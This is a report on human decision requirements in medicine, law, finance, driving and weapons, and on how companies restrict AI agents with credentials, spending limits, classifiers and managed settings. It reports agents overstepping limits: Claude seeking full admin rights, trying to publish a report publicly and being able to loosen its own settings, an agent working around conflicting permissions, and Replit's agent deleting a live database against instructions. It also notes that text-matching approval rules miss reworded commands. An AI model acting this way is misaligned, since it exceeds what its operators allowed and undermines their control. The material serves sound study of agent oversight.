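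## Where a person must still decide: medicine, law, finance, driving and weapons

General AI laws let most agents act alone, but many professions have older rules about who may make a decision and who answers for it. These rules have kept people in charge much better in medicine and law than in finance or driving. US officials say people still decide on military strikes, though the pace of the 2026 war with Iran makes it hard to know how much those people decide.

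| Field | What a machine may do alone | Who answers for the decision | Source of the requirement | Direction by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A few narrow tasks, such as screening for one eye disease | A licensed clinician | Licensing laws, device approval, malpractice law | Loosening slowly, with some new restrictions |
| Law | Research and drafting | Whoever signs the filing | Court rules | Tightening |
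| Finance | Trading and managing portfolios | The licensed firm and some named executives | Financial regulation | Loose before AI agents arrived |
| Driving | Carrying passengers in permitted areas | The company that holds the permit | State permits, product liability | Loosened, with reversals |
| Weapons | Shooting down incoming missiles | A military commander | Military policy | Unclear |

### Medicine

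Licensing laws generally allow only people to practise medicine, while diagnostic software needs approval as a medical device. Most medical AI is still used only for advice, but regulators can approve software to decide alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting the image.

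Breast screening provides some of the best evidence of what happens when AI takes over part of a doctor's work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared double reading with a system in which software scored each scan first and also advised the radiologists. One radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read high-risk scans, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

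In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That implies about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so nearly nine women in ten had only one human reader. Even so, screening found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found a false positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference may be due to chance.

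At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial can't show how well the software would do alone. But it suggests that a screening programme can cut nearly half of the human work and still require a person to decide. If the Swedish radiologists looked less carefully at scans they knew the software had rated low-risk, the effect wasn't large enough to reduce the number of cancers found. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists, so other countries can't necessarily copy the arrangement.

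Some US states have added requirements that a person make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Later that year, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care.

Utah, by contrast, lets an AI system from a start-up called Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for $4 each. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements for Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers and ADHD drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors check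 the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system is meant to handle that class alone.

So far the system has been less independent than this suggests. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, having learned of the agreement only after it began. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In July the board still wanted the pilot stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*), but Utah is not known to have suspended it.

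In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. So for every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor wanted to check further. Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that was the company's own review of a different task. The comparison with doctors was also too strict in one respect, since some doctors would have renewed those 65 prescriptions without asking for more information.

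Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. This is close to what the liability objection predicts, because Utah relaxed the rule for a company whose insurer would carry some of the risk. But the insurer's share of the risk is unclear. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget cites, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's mistakes injure patients.

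### Law

A lawyer can leave all of the research and drafting to AI, but can't delegate responsibility for what reaches the court. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made reasonable inquiries and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the case.

Courts began to hold users of AI responsible for their filings in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, after two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. That is an increase of about five cases a day, although some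 of the additions may be older decisions. The list also includes people who represented themselves, who do not risk losing a law licence.

Courts can impose severe penalties when lawyers don't check AI's work. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases that a defence lawyer cited did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never personally checked the citations. In February 2026 Judge Failla made the client lose the case by default, and in October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Failla did not object to using AI for research and writing, but found that citing cases "without reading them" was a violation even if the lawyer's explanation was true. The court would therefore not accept AI work checked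 only by another AI, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state has tightened its court rules to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist. It also cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools invented or misrepresented material in 17% to 33% of answers. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer using a tool with that error rate would need to check every answer.

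It is harder to say how often lawyers do check. A judge or an opponent may notice an invented case, but nobody publishes a count of the correct filings that lawyers signed without reading. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people file documents under the lawyer's login, and one filing still contained a chatbot's remark, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Courts don't always punish a careless signature. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented citations but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility.

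### Finance

Financial regulators stopped expecting a person to approve each transaction long before AI agents existed. Instead, they require limits on the machine and hold a firm responsible for it. Under a US rule from 2010, a broker that gives computers access to the market must have automatic checks that block orders above set limits, and its chief executive must certify each year that these controls comply with the rule. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

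The chief executive therefore signs for a system that may send millions of orders he or she will never see. The signature can still be useful if the threat of blame makes somebody test the controls. It did not protect Knight Capital, and the SEC's complaints about the firm included its 2012 certificate.

Automated investment advisers have managed portfolios for more than a decade without a person approving each trade. In the United States, the firm must put its clients' interests first whether a person or a program chooses the investments. Language-model agents are less predictable than these programs, so supervisors have started to add conditions. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, listed agents that act without human validation and approval among the risks in its 2026 oversight report. Much as the Financial Stability Board advised banks, FINRA asked firms to consider where they need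 a human in the loop, but it did not ask for a person at every step.

This may be tolerable in finance because money can usually compensate for the harm, as when a bank refunds a customer for a bad trade, and regulators make many firms hold enough capital to pay. Doctronic couldn't reverse a patient's kidney damage by paying compensation.

### Driving

Driverless cars are the best test of the liability objection, because Marchant and Lindor wrote about them before any company sold rides in one. They expected manufacturers to face large claims even if their cars were much safer than human drivers.

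The first big setback came on 24 October 2023, when the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Smart Cities Dive reported that Cruise at first withheld the part of the video showing the dragging. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV decided that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver.

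General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. By then its subsidiary Cruise had lost more than $10 billion and had earned less than $500 million in revenue, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and turned to systems that assist a driver. Damages for the injured pedestrian were probably a tiny part of the losses, and the crash hurt Cruise through losing its permit and the harm to its reputation.

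Carmakers can also be sued over driver-assistance systems. In 2019 a driver in Florida bent down to look for a dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Stempel, 2026). Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla was still trying to overturn it in November, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

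Keeping a human on the loop did not protect Tesla from liability. The driver admitted being distracted and settled separately, yet the jury held Tesla partly responsible. A carmaker might respond by monitoring drivers' attention more strictly. But it might also conclude that it will face large claims with or without a driver, so liability is a weak reason to keep one. Tesla has since launched its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin. Federal safety regulators opened an investigation the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

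Groups with an obvious interest in the verdict disagree about its effects. Business groups told the appeals court that it could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

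Meanwhile Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has grown quickly. It operated in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In the 2016 survey of American drivers, fewer than 16% had wanted a completely self-driving car. Hiring a driverless car for a short ride is a smaller commitment than buying one, but these passengers still let a machine make driving decisions that could kill them.

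Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury, and 82% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its analysis used crash reports that the government requires, and its earlier research has been peer-reviewed. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The advantage is so large that the choice of roads and Waymo's role in analyzing its own safety probably don't explain all of it.

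These figures let us check Marchant and Lindor's worry. Waymo's rate implies about 180 crashes with injuries, whoever was at fault. If Waymo had paid an average of $100,000 for each, an invented but fairly generous figure, the cost would have been about 7 cents a mile, which a taxi company can afford. A single verdict the size of Tesla's would have added another 90 cents a mile. Alphabet could easily pay that, but a start-up with the same safety record might go bankrupt.

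So liability did not stop driverless cars, but it may have helped limit the field to companies that could survive a bad verdict. The Los Angeles Times names Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla as the main competitors, and all three have enormous resources. The effect of liability is hard to separate from that of development costs. Cruise's $10 billion in losses would have put nearly any start-up out of business even without a lawsuit. Ford closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, because it did not expect a profit for years.

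Permits seem to have restrained companies more than lawsuits did. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, while the Tesla verdict came more than six years after the death in that case. On 11 November 2026 the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones and recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It has also suspended freeway rides in other states and is testing there with people behind the wheel. Waymo's published safety comparison would not have revealed the problem, because its human crash rates exclude freeways.

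This resembles the process Pinker described, in which regulators see a danger and then restrict the machine. However, California restricted where the cars could go but still let them run without drivers on ordinary streets. Its rules now in effect treat the company as the driver. Since April 2026, police have been able to cite the company for a car's traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

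### Weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. Drexler predicted that people would hand over missile defence decisions for this reason.

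Choosing targets on land allows more time for thought, but AI has made it much faster. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, then presents a commander with possible targets and ways to strike them, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

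American officials maintain that people made the decisions. A spokesman for US Central Command said AI helps soldiers "make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which would have given a single officer time for little more than a glance at each, though many officers may have shared the work. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which summarises American newspaper investigations, says that about 20 people did targeting work that had once needed 2,000 analysts. Even if all 20 had worked around the clock, they would have had about half an hour of one person's time per target. That might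 be enough to confirm a radar station that planners had chosen months earlier, but it is not long to find out whether the database's description of a building is still correct.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Money.bg, sources familiar with the preliminary findings said that the military had used outdated coordinates, although satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring base since about 2017. Press reports also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the cause was an old database entry, an all-human process could have made the same mistake, but the person who approves a strike is supposed to catch such errors, and nobody caught this one.

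Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people may not have been able to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts still need to know when to question a machine's recommendations. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that the systems helped to increase the number of strikes but did not address whether more strikes would win the war. People kept the strategic decisions in Iran, as Drexler expected, but by Feldstein's account leaders confused the pace of strikes with success.

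Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not use Claude for fully automated strikes, and the Pentagon's objection helped end their arrangement. Without such a guarantee, the requirement for human judgment rests mainly on a policy that the Pentagon can change by itself. The Pentagon's refusal does not prove that it plans automated strikes, since armed forces dislike letting suppliers set their rules.

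International law may eventually set firmer limits on autonomous weapons. At talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules for them, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

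### Why some fields kept the person

Cars became driverless even though drivers need licences, crash victims are easy to identify, and police could usually find one person to blame. Medicine and law also have licensed professionals, identifiable victims and one person who signs, but these features don't guarantee that people will stay in charge.

The difference may be that a company can take the driver's place in every respect that matters to the state. It can hold the permit, pay the victims and receive the fines, and regulators can measure its safety over millions of miles. Doctronic is trying to take the place of a doctor who renews prescriptions in a similar way, with insurance and a count of how often doctors disagree with its AI. A lawyer's work is harder to measure because courts rarely find out whether a different argument would have won.

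Doctors and lawyers also have institutions that defend their role. Utah's medical board objected as soon as it learned of the pilot, and judges enforce the duty to check citations in their own courtrooms. Taxi drivers have no licensing board that can discipline a robotaxi. The professions have a financial interest in these rules as well as a concern for safety, so a rule that still requires a human signature does not always show that society thinks one is necessary.

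Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Medicine fits this quite well, but weapons do not, which may be why their omission of military AI matters. Liability can do little to slow an army's adoption of AI. The families in Minab have almost no chance of winning compensation from the US government in US courts, so the share of the damage that the user pays in the earlier calculation of expected liability is close to zero.

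A signature is more than a formality if the signer sometimes refuses. Utah's doctors questioned 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. Swedish radiologists read every scan. By contrast, the New York lawyers signed briefs they had not checked, and a chief executive who certifies a trading system never sees its orders. The military has not published how many of Maven's recommended targets its officers rejected, or how long they spent on each. Commanders could measure both safely in an exercise by mixing a few known hospitals and schools into the recommendations.

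## How businesses restrict their agents, and why

Most office work isn't covered by rules like medical licensing or a court's signature requirements, so a company that gives the work to an agent can mostly decide when a person steps in. Companies have tended to give agents narrow access and keep people at the steps where a mistake would be expensive. The main reason seems to be that agents make mistakes. Fear of legal claims explains some of the restrictions, but fewer than the liability objection implies.

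### Controls on a refund agent

Suppose the shop that charged customers twice uses an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and tells the payment service to return the money. The shop could restrict it in seven ways:

| Control | The shop's setting | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity and credentials | The agent has its own account, which can refund past payments but can't pay anyone new | It refunds customers who are owed nothing |
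| Allowed and forbidden actions | It may refund orders from the past 90 days, but may not change prices or its own settings | A case arises that the rules didn't foresee |
| Sandbox | It runs on an isolated machine that can reach only the order records and the payment service | It misuses one of those two |
| Spending limit | It can pay out $2,000 a day in total | It wastes money within the limit |
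| Approval threshold | An employee approves refunds of more than $100 on any order | The employee clicks yes without looking |
| Log | The system records every message, refund and approval | Nobody reads the log |
| Stop switch | An employee can cancel the agent's credentials at any time | The money has already gone |

The spending limit covers a gap in the approval threshold. If the agent wrongly concluded that 1,000 customers were each owed $40, it could pay out $40,000 without a single refund large enough to need approval. With the daily limit, it would have to stop after 50 refunds. The most the shop can lose without anyone's approval is

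daily limit × days until somebody checks

which is $2,000 if an employee reads the log every evening, and $6,000 if nobody looks over a long weekend. The threshold also has to apply to the order, because otherwise the agent could pay $150 as two refunds of $75.

Limits like these are much stronger when something other than the model enforces them. If the shop only writes "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, the model may misread the rule, or a customer may talk it into an exception. A payment service that enforces the limit will reject a $101 refund whatever the model outputs.

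Narrow credentials also protect a company from an agent that exceeds its instructions in order to finish a task. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode's classifier blocked both actions. Had it missed them, an account that couldn't grant administrative roles would still have prevented the first, and a machine that couldn't reach the public site would have prevented the second.

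In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly advised companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. Microsoft sells software for managing this kind of access, but the advice is still sensible. Shops already limit what a new employee can refund. The comparison is weakest on speed, since a faulty agent could pay out in minutes what might take a dishonest clerk weeks.

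### Who can change the settings

Restrictions on an agent do little good if the employees they slow down can switch them off, so several products let administrators lock the restrictions. In Claude Code, administrators can distribute "managed" settings, which an employee's own settings cannot override, according to Anthropic. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar settings file for CoCo, the data company's coding agent, kept in a folder that only administrators can change. CoCo's desktop app, however, doesn't enforce the administrator's restrictions on accounts, although it reads them.

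Claude Code offers rules of different strengths, which Anthropic explains in its guide to configuring auto mode:

- A managed "deny" rule blocks an action before the classifier sees it, and no employee can override it.
- An "ask" rule brings back the permission prompt for certain commands, even in auto mode. It works by matching text, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command written another way.
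- A "soft deny" rule is a sentence in ordinary English that the classifier reads. An employee can add an exception that overrides it.

If the shop wanted to be certain that its coding agent never ran a particular command on the live payment system, it would need a deny rule and, ideally, to give the agent credentials that didn't work there.

Anthropic can also more easily weaken the rules that require a person's approval. On 9 November 2026 it changed how Claude Code treats "mods", add-ons that Claude can write for itself. According to Anthropic's release notes, the tools a mod calls no longer trigger a permission prompt, even if the user's own ask rules would require one, but deny rules and the organisation's policies still apply. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had closed a different gap by making Claude ask before editing the local copy of the organisation's settings, which it could otherwise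 change to loosen its own restrictions.

Administrators can also restrict an agent without involving a person. Under a setting that Anthropic added on 6 November, Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed a permission prompt and carries on with the rest of the task. According to Anthropic, recent versions do much the same by default when a program runs Claude Code unattended, denying any action that would need approval unless the company has allowed it in advance. A refund agent built this way could do only what the shop had listed.

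Spending limits and logs may not cover what a manager assumes. In October, Anthropic added monthly budgets that a group of developers can share. These cap what a company pays to use Claude but wouldn't stop an agent from giving away the company's money, so the shop would still need a limit at the payment service. Anthropic's system for compliance checks doesn't record every command Claude Code runs, according to *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*, a post on the blog of the IT company Classmethod. A company that wanted to reconstruct an accident would have to combine its logs with other records.

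Administrators also had a say in whether employees could use auto mode. When Anthropic introduced it on Team plans in March 2026, an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams. It remained optional on Claude Enterprise and for customers who reach Claude through Anthropic's API or cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock, an exception also reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too within about a month.

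By November the exception had gone, and new interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. In about eight months, auto mode had changed from something a company had to approve to a default that administrators could turn off for a whole organisation. The change is better evidence of Anthropic's confidence in auto mode than of what its customers wanted, because Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many administrators turned it off.

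### What companies did in 2025

The best study of how businesses use agents is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

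In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. The interviews suggest that companies did this deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't do something else instead. Only one of the 20 agents explored freely, and it did so in a sandbox where automatic checks tested its code.

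A limit of 10 steps can still allow a lot of autonomy. The refund agent needs perhaps three steps to read a complaint, find the order and pay, so it could handle thousands of complaints without reaching the limit. What an agent can do in one step may matter more. Six of the interviewed teams dealt with this by letting the agent read information but not change anything. One such agent investigates faults in a company's systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. That agent is close to a Tool AI by the definitions used here.

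Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. The team found that the agent could still get around the restrictions when the permissions on different tools and documents conflicted.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users judge whether the output is correct. "Mainly" may be too strong, because respondents could choose several methods and 52% also used an AI model as a judge. The figure combines checks during development with checks on live work, so it doesn't mean that people approved 74% of agents' actions.

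These businesses could often tolerate slow responses, which weakens Gwern's argument that owners will remove human reviewers to save time. About two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Some teams said an agent that took minutes was still about ten times faster than the people who had done the job before. But reviewers also cost money, and 72% of respondents gave reducing hours of human work as a reason for building an agent.

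The sample is small and not representative. Pan and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and at events for people who build agents, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. A company embarrassed by its agent had good reason to decline. The survey questions were optional, so the 68% comes from 60 answers and the 74% from only 31. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

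The figures are also old for this field. Many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. No one appears to have repeated the study.

The newer evidence mostly comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 named four businesses that used auto mode as their default. Garner Health had set it for all 550 of its employees. Adobe's agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their work in the morning. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they were bypassing the checks. Since mid-May, the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

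At Adobe and Nuro, a person now reviews the work at the end instead of stepping in during it. These examples suggest that some established companies no longer want a person to step in every few actions, at least for code that an engineer will read before it goes live. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they don't show how common the change is.

### Mistakes or lawsuits

Pan and colleagues asked developers to rank their challenges. Technical performance, which includes reliability, came first for 38%. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and governance, which includes liability, for 3%. At first sight, this is strong evidence that companies keep people involved because agents make mistakes, not because of the law.

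However, only 29 people answered the question, so the 3% is one person. The question was also about what makes agents hard to build or run, not why a company has someone check them. An engineer might find reliability the hardest problem even if the company requires the check for legal reasons. The interviews are better evidence, because the teams said they had limited their agents' autonomy to make them more reliable. But the interviews also included five cases in which older systems and existing security or compliance requirements had limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it.

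The checks a shop places on the refund agent may help show whether it mainly fears lawsuits or losing money. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may have a legal claim, so a shop that mainly feared lawsuits would have an employee check refusals. A shop that feared losing money would check large payments instead, because when the agent pays too much, the shop loses its own money and nobody sues. An approval threshold on payments is therefore a sign of ordinary business caution, and would make sense even if the shop faced no legal risk.

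Another test is whether businesses reduce their checks as agents improve, as they should if the checks are there because agents make mistakes. Liability would give a company reason to keep checking a very reliable agent only if the agent could do enormous damage, or if the company thought a court would want to see that a person had been involved.

Checks on coding agents weakened during 2026, even though the law was moving slightly in favour of people who sue. California's ban on defendants blaming the AI took effect in January, and Anthropic loosened its settings for businesses between March and November. Better models, a better classifier and competition from other coding agents explain this more easily than any change in liability. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less often as Claude Code succeeded more often on their hardest tasks, which fits this explanation. This evidence is limited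 because Anthropic chose the defaults, while its customers bear much of the risk.

The law explains why Claude Code still starts with permission prompts in organisations that use Anthropic's health-privacy settings. These customers use the same agent and classifier as everyone else, so reliability can't easily account for the difference. This is about the clearest sign in the product of legal caution keeping a person in the loop, though it could reflect fear of regulators as much as of lawsuits. The restriction is mild, because these users can still switch to auto mode.

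### Human steering at Google DeepMind

Neither explanation fits Google DeepMind perfectly. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Fear of lawsuits explains this poorly, because a person who only wanted to protect the company in court would approve the finished change rather than help write it.

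Unreliability probably accounts for some of the 88%. But steering can also mean telling the agent what to build, which even a perfectly reliable agent would need. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, most of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it was not asking for permission. The most frequent reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of the pauses were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval. Claude classified the pauses, and it may not have had good reasons for stopping.

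This kind of involvement could outlast both the agents' mistakes and the fear of lawsuits, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* predicted. It is also some comfort to people who hope humans will keep making the important choices. But a single figure can't show a trend. If 95% of changes had needed a person a year earlier, 88% would suggest that people were withdrawing.

### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

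This result is attractive to a manager deciding how much review to pay for. Unless the company also doubled the time it spent on review, each change got less human attention than before, apparently without harm. If approval existed to catch mistakes, it would be expected to fade in this way, as managers saw that quality had held up and paid for less checking.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the company is now making twice as many changes, so reversing the same share means twice as many bad ones. If it had been reversing 2 changes in every 100 (an invented figure), it would now be reversing 4 in every 200. The measure also excludes faults that nobody has noticed, and reviewers with less time per change would notice fewer of them. A security hole, for example, can go unnoticed in working code for years.

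### After an accident

The restrictions a company adds just after an accident are good evidence of what it worries about. The company has learned more about what its agent can do wrong, and the law usually hasn't changed.

Amazon said it introduced compulsory peer review for access to live systems after the 13-hour outage that one of its coding agents caused in December 2025. A colleague now has to agree before an employee, or an agent using the employee's access, can change those systems. When the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access rights, not the AI.

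The software company Replit responded to a failure mostly by limiting what its agent could reach. In July 2025 its coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them. Nothing outside the model had enforced Lemkin's instruction, whereas separate databases protect customers even when the agent ignores their instructions.

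Neither company is known to have acted because of a lawsuit. But both had a strong commercial reason to act, because customers won't keep their data with a company whose agents delete it. Cloud service contracts also commonly limit compensation for an outage to credit on the customer's next bill, so even a long outage may lead to few large claims.

Both companies sell coding agents, so they had an interest in describing the accidents as problems that better settings could fix, and both kept selling the agents afterwards. A business that quietly abandoned its agent after an accident would probably never make the news, so these two cases may understate how much an accident can deter a company from using agents.
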